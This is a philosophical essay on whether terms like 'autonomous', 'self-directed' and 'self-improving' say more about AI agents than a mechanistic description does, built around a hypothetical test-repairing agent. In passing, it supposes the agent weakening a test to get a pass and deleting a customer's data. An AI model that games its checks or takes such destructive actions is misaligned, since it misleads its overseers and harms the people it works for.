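# Whether calling AI agents autonomous or self-directed says more than a description of their mechanism

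## The question, and what counts as describing a mechanism

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by acting, taking in the result, and acting again. In most current agents, a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, outputs the next action, and ordinary software carries it out, for example by running a command or editing a file. Engineers, companies and governments call such systems autonomous and self-directed, and call some of them self-regulating or self-improving. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a study of agents and the law, gives several official examples, including the New South Wales government's description of agents as able to "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Autonomy*, "autonomous" first described self-governing Greek city-states and became a common description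 of persons only in the Enlightenment. People disagree about what such words add to an explanation of how a machine works.

Suppose a software company leaves an agent running overnight on one of its programs. The program has a few hundred tests, short scripts that each check one behaviour and report a pass or a fail, and the company has told the agent to keep them passing. The agent picks which failures to work on, checks its own patches, and writes notes that its later runs read. Call it the repair agent. Its model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, and these stay fixed while it runs. Around the model sits a harness, the program that assembles the model's input and executes its output. A run goes as follows:

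1. The harness builds a prompt from the company's instruction, a list of tools (read a file, edit a file, run the tests), the latest test report and the contents of a memory file.
2. The model produces text that ends in a tool call, for example a request to open the file that a failing test mentions.
3. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the prompt.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, so each output of the model depends on what the last call returned.
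5. After an edit, the model's output usually calls the test runner. A failure goes back into the prompt as an error message. On a pass, the harness saves the patch.
6. The loop stops when every test passes, when it has gone round fifty times, or when the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent and can instruct, approve or stop it) halts it.
7. The harness prompts the model for a short note on what worked and appends the note to the memory file, which the next run reads at step 1.

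In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) write a system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment it acts on, and U the user or institution that delegates the task. They describe the whole configuration because changing the available commands or the form of the feedback can alter what happens even if the model's weights stay the same. Step 7 is the repair agent's update rule, the procedure that changes an agent's parameters, memory, tools or code in response to feedback. Here it changes only the memory. Zhu and Cai cite Reflexion, an early language-model agent whose designers showed that storing and rereading written feedback on failures can improve later attempts without changing the weights.

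Suppose someone who has read all seven steps is then told that the repair agent works autonomously and improves itself. The question is whether she has learned anything new. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the technical field, calls self-improvement "an inherently self-referential process", which sounds like more than a later run reading a text file. The added description is also vaguer than it looks, because "self-" has several meanings and engineers grade autonomy on different scales.

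### Parts, activities and where to stop

The repair agent is a learned agent, which means that it acts in a loop with its surroundings under a policy that training produced and nobody wrote by hand. A policy determines the next action, such as which file to open, given what has happened so far. A thermostat also acts in a loop, but it isn't a learned agent, because an engineer wrote its rule and can point to it.

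The seven steps and the list of parts together describe a mechanism. A mechanism description here states a system's parts, what each does, how they connect, and the inputs and rules that fix the system's behaviour. The idea comes from the philosophy of science. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up to a finish. Their standard example is a nerve signal crossing a synapse. One cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, whose voltage then changes. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, reports that most philosophers in this tradition accept some such pairing of things with what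 they do. A complete description leaves no gap between one stage and the next. Machamer and colleagues focused on neurobiology and molecular biology and left other fields open, but they remark that an algorithm becomes an actual mechanism once hardware runs it, so the repair agent counts as one.

Machamer and colleagues say that how far down a description must go depends on the field. Each discipline "bottoms out" in parts it treats as unproblematic, so a molecular biologist stops at molecules and seldom goes on to quantum mechanics. The seven steps bottom out at "the model produces text", though one could continue to layers of artificial neurons, then to multiplications, then to transistors. Machamer and colleagues also distinguish a mechanism schema, an abstract description whose details someone can fill in, from a mechanism sketch, which contains black boxes whose workings nobody yet knows.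 The seven steps are a schema of the loop but closer to a sketch of the model, because engineers can list every multiplication in the model and still only partly explain why those multiplications led to one file rather than another.

A fair comparison fixes a level of description, completes the description at that level without using the disputed word, and only then adds the word. If the description is only a sketch, a word like "self-directed" can seem informative merely because it supplies a detail that a fuller description would have included, such as the fact that nobody assigns the failures one by one. The opposite mistake is to include "regulates" or "decides" in the description from the start and then observe that "self-directed" adds nothing to it.

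### Four things the words could be doing

The most deflationary answer is that the words are shorthand for a description of the mechanism, and tell someone who has that description nothing new. "It works autonomously" would mean that steps 2 to 5 run with no approval prompt, and "it improves itself" would mean step 7. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, hold a view of this sort about "agentic", on which an agentic system is a loop that generates text, parses it, calls tools, stores intermediate states and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Some researchers declare their shorthand. A note in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of language-model agents, explains that "believed" and "refused" are used for brevity and refer to observable behaviour and self-reports. LaCroix and colleagues object to undeclared shorthand because a word with a thin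 technical definition still evokes its everyday meaning, and the speaker can retreat to the definition when challenged. They call this practice "glosslighting".

A word has functional content if it groups different mechanisms that share a pattern useful for prediction or explanation. A second agent might have no memory file, and its operator might retrain its parameters each week on the patches that passed. A third agent's harness might rewrite its own prompt template after every failure. The three agents have different parts and update rules, and a description of one doesn't mention the other two, but "it improves itself" applies to them all. In each case, the phrase gives us reason to expect that later runs will repair more than earlier ones and that a faulty test will do lasting damage, because the fault affects whatever the update rule changes.

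The words would have irreducible content if they named a fact that no description of parts and their causal relations captures. The classic example is Immanuel Kant's account of the will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an autonomous will for Kant operates independently of every contingent empirical influence, including appetite and desire, and gives itself its own law. He held that human beings are subject to causes in the realm of experience but free in a second, "noumenal" realm. If "autonomous" means that, a perfect account of the repair agent's circuitry would not settle whether it was autonomous, and the same is true of a brain. Critics call the second realm extravagant, and Thomas Hill has suggested reading Kant as describing only how we must think of ourselves when we act. Few people who sell software mean anything so strong, but some who object to the word seem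 to take it that way. *Mind The Gap* objects that regulators have written rules for an agent "capable of spontaneously forming intentions" and says that no such agent exists.

A word can also have normative content, which means it assigns a standing, such as being answerable for something or being owed respect. When a hospital's lawyer calls a patient's refusal of surgery autonomous, she is telling the surgeons not to operate. Kant based human dignity on autonomy, and many philosophers who reject the rest of his theory have kept that part. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, observes that the concept combines a description of what we are with a prescription for what we ought to be. If the repair agent deletes a customer's data and the company's spokesman says it was acting autonomously, he may be reporting that no employee approved the command. He may also be shifting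 some of the blame to the agent, and LaCroix and colleagues point out that people ordinarily take an agent to be morally responsible.

One sentence can carry several of these contents at once, which is a large part of why disputes over it go round in circles.

### Why dependence on a mechanism does not settle the matter

The shorthand answer doesn't follow from the premise that everything the repair agent does depends on its mechanism. The premise is hard to deny, at least for software, but a complete description of the mechanism could still leave something for another word to add. An example in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) shows why.

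The example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by John Conway, in which each cell is on or off and one rule determines its next state. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is; if exactly three are on, it will be on at the next moment; otherwise it will be off. The rule determines everything that happens, so anyone who has it and a starting position can calculate the grid's whole future exactly. Yet people who watch the game soon talk about "gliders", five-cell shapes that travel diagonally, and "eaters", which destroy a glider in four moments. Dennett quotes a description of an eater at work that includes the words "The eater then repairs itself", which applies a "self-" word to something whose mechanism is a single rule.

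Dennett points out that talking about gliders in the Game of Life introduces objects and generalisations missing from the cell-by-cell account, even though he calls such talk a "transparent foreshortening" of that account, which sounds like shorthand. Nothing moves at the level of cells, whereas gliders are lasting objects that travel. Generalisations about gliders hold usually, or as long as no debris drifts in, and a person who knows them can predict what a large arrangement will do without computing any cells.

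Dennett distinguishes three stances for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from the state of the parts and the laws they follow. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing has working components and predicts that they will do their jobs. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as having beliefs and goals and predicts what it would be sensible for it to do. For example, a big enough configuration in Conway's Game of Life could run a chess program. Predicting its next move from the physical stance would mean tracking trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand time steps, whereas a predictor taking the intentional stance would just look for a good chess move. The physical stance is more reliable, but it usually requires an impractical amount of computation.

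Dennett uses a test from information theory to answer the objection that such patterns exist only in the eye of the beholder. A picture made of 900 black or white dots can always be transmitted dot by dot, in 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, a description like "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these" is shorter. If the dots are random, no shorter description exists. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it. The same test applies to a year of the repair agent's logs. "It keeps the tests passing" compresses them a good deal, and would also compress the logs of an agent with a different model and harness.

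The test allows two people to find different patterns in the same data, predict well with them, and still disagree about particular cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them. Dennett accepts this awkward consequence. One engineer describes the repair agent as keeping the tests passing, and another describes it as keeping the program working. Their predictions agree on most nights but differ when the easiest way to get a pass is to weaken the test. Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett discusses as a stricter realist, would want to know which description matches a structure inside the system. Philosophers still disagree about whether functional content needs such a structure or only a record of successful prediction, and this disagreement bears on every "self-" word.

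### Taking the name away and putting a better one back

The existence of a real pattern does not justify every label someone gives it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers named pieces of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then treated the names as evidence. Mitchell (2021) reprints the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and thought they misled many people, "most prominently" the programmer. He suggested renaming the main loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that stored the "fact" that happiness is a state of mind. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program records that happiness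 is a G1073 and no longer appears to know what happiness is.

Suppose the repair agent's programmers had called step 7 REFLECT_ON_SELF, and we rename it G0412. The step still takes the log of a run, gets a paragraph from the model and appends it to a file. If the agent repairs more failures with the file than without it, we can still say so, since anyone can repeat the comparison. We lose the suggestion that the agent has examined itself, but only "until proven innocent", in McDermott's phrase, because further evidence could justify the original name. Renaming removes only what the name alone supported and leaves functional content intact, since an eater labelled G0001 still destroys gliders.

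An example from Mitchell complicates the shorthand answer, because whether a word is shorthand depends partly on who is listening. When the head of DeepMind talked about the "goal" of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, his colleagues knew what the word stood for, but the public did not. Mitchell also suspects that such words shape even the experts' thinking.

If a familiar word fails McDermott's test, one can drop it or replace it with something exact. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called such replacement explication and described it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). His everyday example was warmth, a vague notion that physicists replaced with temperature. Carnap thought a good replacement should be similar enough to the old concept to serve in most of the cases where people used it. It should also have exact rules of use, be fruitful, meaning that it appears in many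 general statements, and be as simple as the other demands allow. The demand for fruitfulness brings Carnap close to Dennett, since a term that supports many generalisations picks out a pattern.

Zhu and Cai offer something like an explication when they restrict "autonomy" to sustained, goal-directed control in which a system selects and revises its actions under delegated authority. They also show how a replacement can fail. People call an agent "more autonomous" when it chooses better with the same tools, when it gets more tools, or when its authorisation, checking and recovery become more reliable. An operator who gives the repair agent the password to the live server makes only the second change. A single term covering all three changes would support hardly any generalisations.

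P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that replacing a concept with an exact substitute may simply change the subject, leaving anyone puzzled by the old concept as puzzled as before. The objection is strongest when the old word had normative content. An engineer can define "autonomous" as "runs with no approval step", which is exact, simple and useful for writing manuals. But the customer whose data the repair agent deleted can't use that definition to work out who is to blame.

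## Three meanings of the prefix "self-"

To find an exact replacement for "self-improving" or "self-directed", we first have to know what the prefix means, and its meaning varies. The philosopher John Perry gives the simplest account in his essay *The self*. "Self" is mostly a piece of grammar that turns "him" into "himself", and we use it when whoever does something is also the one it happens to. If Mark Twain shot himself in the foot, he both fired the gun and was hit. The prefix works the same way in Perry's examples, such as self-love and self-promotion, where "the object is the same as the agent". None of this requires the word "self" to name an inner thing, and the philosopher David Velleman also denies that it names one.

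But a self-built house did not build itself.

### Evidence from compound words

In *Reflexive nominal compounds* (2011), the linguist Ekkehard König compared English words like "self-assessment" with their counterparts in nine other languages. He traced the first part of these words to intensifiers, such as "herself" in "the director herself opened the letter". There, "herself" stresses that the director opened the letter rather than her staff, not that she did something to herself. English reflexive pronouns seem to have developed from this intensifier, according to *The development of complex reflexives and intensifiers in English* (2000), so it isn't surprising that "self-" can still imply a contrast with other people.

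König puts self-control and self-help in different semantic types. In *Being itself*, Angster and Gaeta (2023) explain his distinction with German words that contain *selbst* ("self"). The target of self-criticism is surprising because people mostly criticise others. When a village has self-administration, the surprise is who administers it, since one might have expected a higher authority.

In both of these examples the agent still acts on itself. Angster and Gaeta found exceptions in a random sample of 1,000 longer compounds containing *selbst*, taken from a German web corpus of 16.5 billion words and punctuation marks. In "blood-sugar self-measurement", a patient measures her blood sugar, not herself, and does so without a nurse. In "steam-locomotive self-construction", a hobbyist builds a locomotive that one would expect to come from a factory. "Hay self-ignition" has no agent. Hay in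 a barn can catch fire, and *selbst* means only that nobody lit it. According to *Intensifier or anticausative?* (2026), *selbst* in German and *auto-* in Italian can both work like this when the verb allows a switch from "someone ignites the hay" to "the hay ignites", which drops the person from the sentence.

Angster and Gaeta conclude that *selbst* marks an unexpected participant, and that context determines whom the listener expected. König had argued that German should have no word for "self-shaving", since people normally shave themselves. Angster and Gaeta found the word in a web description of a mechanical shaving device, and found "self-shaver" in a text where barbers normally did the shaving. The prefix was useful there because readers expected a barber to do the shaving. Their evidence is about German, but English has similar words, such as "self-service".

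### Acting on itself and acting by itself

Let R(x, y) mean that x does R to y. On the reflexive reading, "a self-Rs" means R(a, a), as in "Twain shot Twain". To check such a claim, we have to know what *a* is. When the repair agent writes its note in step 7, it changes a part of itself if *a* is the whole configuration of model, harness and memory file, but it changes something else if *a* is only the model, which stays the same. Many everyday uses are looser. For example, we call it self-praise when a novelist praises her own novel. König, whom Angster and Gaeta quote, allows x and y to be closely related things. A looser form of the reflexive reading is therefore R(a, p), where p is a part or product of *a*.

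On the independence reading, "*a* self-Rs" means that *a* does R without a contribution of kind *c* from *b*. The patient measures her blood sugar (R) without a nurse (*b*) drawing the blood (*c*). If "does" includes things that merely happen to *a*, the hay fits too, because it catches fire (R) without anybody (*b*) lighting it (*c*).

A claim of independence is incomplete unless it specifies *b* and *c*. The repair agent fixes tests without its operator approving each patch, but not without its operator's instruction or electricity from the power company. "By itself" would apply to nothing if it ruled out every contribution from anyone, and to everything if the absence of any one contribution were enough. Two engineers can therefore agree on every fact about the repair agent and still disagree about whether it works "by itself", because one is thinking of approval and the other of instruction.

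The term "self-driving" has caused this kind of trouble. The standards body SAE International (2021) advises against it because its meaning depends on unstated assumptions about what driving is and who the driver is. Some people use it when no driver is present, others when no user is driving, and others when the system does any part of the driving, which would include a car that only keeps itself in its lane. The three uses fill in *b* and *c* differently.

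A description of the agent's mechanism is enough to settle both kinds of claim, provided it covers the relevant parts and inputs. For someone who has such a description, "self-" in either sense is shorthand, or at most a useful way of grouping the agent with others.

### The shopper and the trail of sugar

Perry's best-known example needs another meaning of "self-". In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with each lap, but he never caught up. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped and straightened it.

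The reflexive reading was already true during the chase, since Perry was following Perry. He even believed, correctly, that the person he was following was making a mess. But he did not think "I am making a mess". The thought "John Perry is making a mess" would have made him stop only if he also believed that he was John Perry. In a variant of the story, mirrors at the ends of the aisle show Perry his own reflection, which he takes for another shopper. He points and correctly says "he is making a mess", but he pushes his cart faster instead of stopping.

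On the first-person reading, "*a* self-Rs" means that *a* does R to *a* and represents the thing it does R to as itself.

Perry explains the difference by separating what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" will probably look in their own carts, even though each has a belief about a different person. Grouping them by that state lets us predict what they will do, although their brains may differ in many ways, and this gives the first-person reading functional content.

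Hector-Neri Castañeda had earlier studied how we report such thoughts in other people. "The shopper thinks that he is making a mess" could describe Perry looking in the mirror or Perry looking in his cart. Castañeda wrote "he*" for the sense that English can express with "he himself". *The Irreducibility of the Indexical 'I'* examines this notation. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, retells Castañeda's example of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory to an injury. The soldier could read every history of the battle and know more about its hero than anyone else, without knowing that he himself was the hero.

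Castañeda argued that no name or description can replace "he*". Boër and Lycan's *Who, Me?* (1980) tries to refute this. Even if Castañeda was right, it wouldn't follow that the first-person reading has irreducible content in the sense that matters here. His thesis is about whether one way of reporting a thought can replace another, so a description of Perry's brain might still explain why he stopped.

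The distinction applies to software too. Suppose the repair agent finds the log line "agent 7 broke the build" and undoes agent 7's last change. If the repair agent is agent 7, it has corrected its own work. But it may have nothing that connects the label "agent 7" with the process now reading the log. It is then in the same position as Perry before he looked in his cart.

### Whether acting requires a first-person thought

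Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, thinks an agent can direct its own actions without a thought of itself. He complains that many readers wrongly took him to claim that action requires a mental word for "I" or "now". When a waiter puts a beer in front of him, he learns something about his own situation by seeing the mug, and he moves his own arm by reaching for it. Perception and movement are already tied to the person who has them, so no inner label is necessary.

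Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, argues that people can act intentionally without first-person thought. He builds on an example from the philosopher Ofra Magidor. Ofra intends that the charity Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. Her intention refers to Oxfam but not to her. She forms no further intention about reaching, just as she forms none about how to move her shoulder blade, because processes below the level of thought select the means.

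Morgan argues that Ofra, rather than somebody else, donates because the intention is hers, and a person's intentions can be carried out only through that person's own actions. He tests this with a science-fiction case in which he takes control of another person's unconscious body and uses it to shoot the President. He says the shooting is still his action, and the other person has done nothing. Since nobody else could act on Ofra's intention, she doesn't need the thought "I am the one to do it".

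Morgan thinks thoughts about the present are different. If someone intends at 12.03 to do her physiotherapy exercises at some point, that doesn't explain why she does them at 12.03, because people can hold an intention for hours or years before acting on it. She has to pick a moment, and Morgan finds it hard to see how she could do so without a thought like "now is the time".

He admits that clear examples of action without first-person thought are hard to find in adult humans, who easily notice their own intentions, but he argues that the first-person thought may be present without explaining the action. His argument also rests on a premise about persons that may not hold for software. An orchestrating program can give one agent's plan to another to carry out, so knowing where a plan came from doesn't tell us which agent will act on it. Something else has to determine that, but it could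 be a routing rule in the harness, which doesn't have to represent anything as "me". An agent can therefore be self-directed in the independence sense without any first-person thought.

### Seven terms from AI

The table gives the reading that best fits the usual technical sense of each term. For the independence terms, it also fills in *b* and *c*.

| Term | Reading | Written out |
|---|---|---|
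| Self-driving | Independence | The car drives without a person (*b*) steering, braking or watching the road (*c*, which varies with the speaker) |
| Self-supervised | Independence | The model learns without annotators (*b*) labelling its training examples (*c*) |
| Self-play | Reflexive | The program plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself |
| Self-correcting | Reflexive, applied to a product | The model revises output that it produced |
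| Self-regulating | Reflexive | The system keeps one of its own variables within limits |
| Self-directed | Independence | The agent works without its operator (*b*) choosing each task (*c*) |
| Self-improving | Reflexive | The system changes its own parameters, memory, tools or code and then does better |

Passengers who say "the car drives itself" care that they no longer have to drive, though the sentence looks reflexive. Most of them would still call the car self-driving if a computer in a distant building did all the driving.

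In self-supervised learning, a training program hides the next word of a text, has the model predict it, and compares the prediction with the actual word. The right answers come from the text, so the reflexive reading of "self-", that the model supervises itself, would be false. The training is independent of people only in a narrow sense, since annotators contribute no labels but people wrote most of the text.

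Self-play belongs with the reflexive terms because it does not specify how much people contribute. The Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero both trained by playing against themselves, but AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, while its successor used none.

"Self-correcting" is reflexive for a similar reason. The repair agent revises its own patches after a test fails, though the company supplied the tests. Similarly, a boiler with a thermostat regulates its own water temperature even though somebody else chose the setting. Some researchers reserve "self-correcting" for models that find their errors with no outside signal, which adds a claim of independence.

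"Self-directed" separates the repair agent, which picks the failures it works on, from an agent whose operator assigns them one at a time. The difference is in what the operator contributes. A reflexive reading of the word would be very uninformative, because every learned agent directs itself in the sense that its policy determines what it does next.

"Self-improving" describes what the system changes but not who designed the change. The repair agent counts as self-improving if its notes help later runs, even though engineers wrote the rule that makes it take notes.

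None of the seven terms requires the first-person reading. For example, a program can play a million games against itself while treating its opponent like any other. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model responds differently to a piece of text because the model wrote it.

Because the readings share a prefix, an argument can change from one to another without anyone noticing. Suppose a manager at the software company reasons as follows:

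1. The repair agent revises its own faulty patches.
2. Anything that revises its own faulty work is self-correcting.
3. Anything self-correcting needs nobody else's help to find its mistakes.
4. So the repair agent needs nobody else's help to find its mistakes.

Premise 2 is true on the reflexive reading and premise 3 on the independence reading, but no single reading makes both true. The conclusion can be false while premise 1 is true. The repair agent finds many of its mistakes because employees wrote tests that its faulty patches fail. If the manager dismisses those employees, the agent will still revise patches that fail existing tests, but it may miss mistakes in new features. To fix the argument, the manager would have to show that the agent finds its mistakes equally well without their tests, and calling it "self-correcting" is no evidence that it does.

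### Governing from the self and governing the self

"Self-governing" has a further ambiguity that matters for people as well as machines. In *Perpetual Openness*, Evanston (2023) distinguishes between governing *from* the self and governing the self. A person governs from the self when she acts on the values and concerns that already make her who she is, and she governs the self when she decides what those values and concerns will be. Only governing the self is clearly reflexive, because the self is then what the person governs.

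Evanston finds the idea of governing from the self in the later work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that people act autonomously when they act on what they cannot help caring about, regardless of where that caring came from. Evanston thinks the source does matter for the fullest kind of autonomy, since upbringing and temperament largely determine the self a person starts with. Removing the effects of upbringing would not solve this problem. Diana Meyers, whose work Evanston draws on, points out that it would leave people controlled by the traits they were born with.

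One of Evanston's examples is Olawale, a young man who has spent his whole life in a small community of Jehovah's Witnesses. After a car crash, he refuses a blood transfusion. Evanston says his doctors must respect the refusal, even if he never had the chance to consider other ways of living. On the independence reading, he decided without the doctors (*b*) choosing for him (*c*), but not without his community (*b*) shaping the values he used to decide (*c*). Both statements are true, and people who argue about whether the choice was really his own may just be filling in *b* and *c* differently.

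The repair agent acts from a policy it acquired in training. Its notes can change how later runs work, but the instruction to keep the tests passing comes from the company. An agent that rewrote its own instructions would come closer to governing the self, at least in the reflexive sense, but it would still have to choose the new instructions using its existing policy. Evanston acknowledges the same difficulty for people, who must already have some self in order to decide what self to have. She proposes that a person stay open to feedback about the parts of herself that she has merely accepted, and treat "Who will I be?" as a question that can have better and worse answers.

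## Whether anything can rule, move or reorganise itself

Evanston's difficulty about choosing a self belongs to a family of very old puzzles, which raise doubts about more than the word "self-governing". If nothing can rule, move or reorganise itself, then calling the repair agent self-directed or self-improving adds something false to the description of its mechanism. Plato, Aristotle and W. Ross Ashby each gave a version of this argument. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. All three reject a strictly reflexive claim, R(a, a), in which the whole of *a* is on both sides of the relation, and accept a weaker claim instead.

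### Plato's master and Aristotle's mover

Plato, in *Republic*, has Socrates call the phrase "master of himself" an absurdity. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever is master of something has it as his subject.
2. So a man who is master of himself is also subject to himself.
3. A master stands above his subject, and nothing stands above itself.
4. So, taken literally, no man is master of himself.

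Plato doesn't state step 3, but it is obvious in his Greek, where the phrase literally means "stronger than himself". Nobody can be stronger than himself, just as nobody can be taller than himself. The argument works for "stronger than" but not for every relation. It fails for "shot", because Twain could shoot Twain.

Plato keeps the phrase "master of himself" and takes it to mean that the better part of a man's soul controls the worse part. The worse part can win because it is larger, and then we call the man licentious. A city is master of itself in the same way, when the wisdom of a few controls the desires of the many. A cobbler in that city obeys its rulers, so the self-mastery belongs to the city rather than to him. Plato adds that the rulers and the ruled agree about who ought to rule.

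Aristotle asks in *Physics* how a thing can move itself. He uses "motion" to mean change in general, including heating and learning as well as travel.

1. A thing undergoing a change has the property it is acquiring only potentially, not yet actually.
2. Whatever produces the change already has that property. A thing that heats others is hot.
3. If a thing changed itself as a whole, it would both have and lack the same property at once. It would be hot and not hot, or it would be teaching a lesson while still learning it.
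4. Nothing can do that, so a self-mover must have one part that causes the motion and another part that undergoes it.

He then argues that the parts can't each move the other, because then there would be no first mover. Nor can the explanation be that one part moves itself, because that part would then be the real self-mover and its motion would need the same explanation. He concludes that a self-mover contains something that causes motion without undergoing it. In his example, A moves B, B moves G, and G moves nothing. The whole ABG moves itself. AB would still move itself without G, but nothing would move without A, since B moves G only while A moves B.

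Step 2 is the weak one, because a whetstone sharpens a knife without being sharp, and two cold sticks grow warm if someone rubs them together. Without step 2, Aristotle hasn't shown that every self-mover must divide into a mover and a part that it moves, though many do.

### Ashby's unchanging rule

Ashby reached a similar conclusion about machines without any premise about heat or teaching. Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, set out to refute the idea that a machine or an organism can by itself change its own organisation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises the reasoning in a notebook page, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. In numbered form:

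1. A system's organisation is the rule that takes its present state to its next state.
2. A self-organising system must, at the very least, change its own organisation.
3. If the rule seems to vary with the system's state, then the real rule was a larger one all along, with the variation written into it, and the larger rule hasn't changed.
4. If the rule varies with an input from outside, then the system didn't change it. Counting the source of the input as part of the system leads back to step 3.
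5. So no system changes its own organisation.

To illustrate step 3, suppose a machine holds a number x and multiplies it at every tick by another number, θ, so that the next value is x' = θx. θ halves at any tick when x is above 10. The machine starts with x = 8 and θ = 2.

| Tick | x | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.125 |
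| 6 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Someone who records only x will find that 16 leads to 32 near the start and to 4 later on, and that 32 leads once to 32 and once to 16. No rule about x alone fits this record. She will say that the machine used to double its number and has since taught itself to shrink it. Someone who records both columns will find one rule that holds at every tick:

F(x, θ) = (θx, θ/2) if x is above 10, and (θx, θ) otherwise.

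F is the same at tick 6 as at tick 0. If θ isn't part of the machine, something outside the machine is changing its rule. If θ is part of the machine, only the machine's state has changed.

The example also bears on Aristotle's objection to parts that move each other. Here x and θ each change the other's next value, and neither needs to be the first mover. A starting pair of values is enough, though somebody had to choose it. Both parts change as they move each other, and the only thing that stays the same is F, which isn't a part of the machine.

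Ashby's view of the mathematics seems to have stayed the same after 1947, while his opinion of the term "self-organizing" got worse. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), he coined "self-organizing system" that year to show that a strictly deterministic machine could exhibit a self-induced change of organisation, which sounds like the reverse of his later view. But Shalizi reports that the 1947 paper already used his later notion of organisation, and showed how organisation can *apparently* change when some variables jump in response to others, as θ does.

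Ashby accepted some uses of the term "self-organizing". Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes him as calling it "perfectly straightforward" for separate parts to join up. But he rejected the idea that a machine can change itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one, writing that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense". He thought a machine can appear to do so only when it is coupled to a second machine that changes it, as in his homeostat, where an upper level reset the connections of a lower one.

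### A network in training

Training a neural network looks like a clear case of a machine changing its own rule. Take a network with a single weight, w, which multiplies its input by w to get its answer. The input is always 2 and the right answer is always 6. After each attempt, a training program adds to w one tenth of the error times the input:

w' = w + 0.1 × (6 − 2w) × 2.

If w starts at 1, the network outputs 2, then 3.6, then 4.56, and continues towards 6. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs will say that the network has changed how it responds to 2, but someone who also sees w will find the same arithmetic at every step. The same is true of a large language model, although it has billions of weights and a full record of its training would also include the order of the data and the state of the random-number generator. Adding real randomness wouldn't change this, because a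 fixed table of probabilities would replace the fixed rule.

In Ashby's terms, the network is one machine and the training program is a second machine that changes it. The network also affects the training program, because the size of each correction depends on the network's answer.

The repair agent's memory file corresponds to θ. On Monday the agent may respond to a failing test by editing the program. By Thursday, once the file includes a note that the test server's clock runs slow, the agent may respond to the same failure by correcting the clock. A single procedure that takes both the failure and the file as input produces both responses. Even an agent that rewrites its own code leaves unchanged the interpreter that runs the code or, if not the interpreter, the processor.

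Ashby's argument is valid, and it shows that no program that has ever run has escaped the rules that determined its behaviour by modifying itself. But very few people mean that when they say a program changes its own rules. In the example, "the rule" can refer to F or to what the machine does with x at a given time, which was doubling at tick 1 and is dividing by eight at tick 6. The machine's own state changed the rule in the second sense. Engineers who say that an agent has altered its policy are using this second sense, and Ashby gives them no reason to retract that claim.

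Ashby's definition also does badly by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness. If fixed laws govern a woman's brain and everything around it, then by this definition she doesn't change her organisation when she learns French, and a term that never applies can't support any generalisations. Ashby also had a looser sense, but it applies too widely. In a passage reprinted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, he argues that a system moving towards equilibrium leaves many states behind and keeps a few, and so "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". On that account a pendulum selects when it comes to rest. Shalizi points out that Ashby's argument is also overstated, because some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states and never settle.

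### Von Foerster's shrinking envelope

At a 1959 conference on self-organising systems in Chicago, the physicist Heinz von Foerster said that no such systems exist. *Understanding Understanding* (von Foerster, 2003) reprints the talk, which was first published in 1960. His proof concerns energy and order rather than rules. It uses entropy, which he treats as a measure of disorder, and the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never falls.

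1. A system that organises itself lowers its own entropy. Otherwise we wouldn't call it self-organising.
2. Put the system and its environment inside a shell that lets no heat through. The environment's entropy must then rise by at least as much as the system's falls, and by more if anything irreversible happens.
3. So the system has made its small universe more disordered, and we might as well call it a disorganising system.
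4. Someone may reply that the shell is too big. Shrink it until it fits the system exactly. The system is now isolated, its entropy can't fall, and if anything irreversible happens inside, the system disorganises itself.
5. Some smaller region inside may still be gaining order, but a shell around that region brings back step 4, and so on until no region is left.

Von Foerster still used the term, but only for "that part of a system that eats energy and order from its environment", and held that it means nothing if we imagine that part cut off from its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* gives the popular version of his conclusion, that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves. This is slightly wrong, because the organism and its environment taken together lose order in step 3. The organism is the part that gains order, though any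 explanation of that gain has to include the environment.

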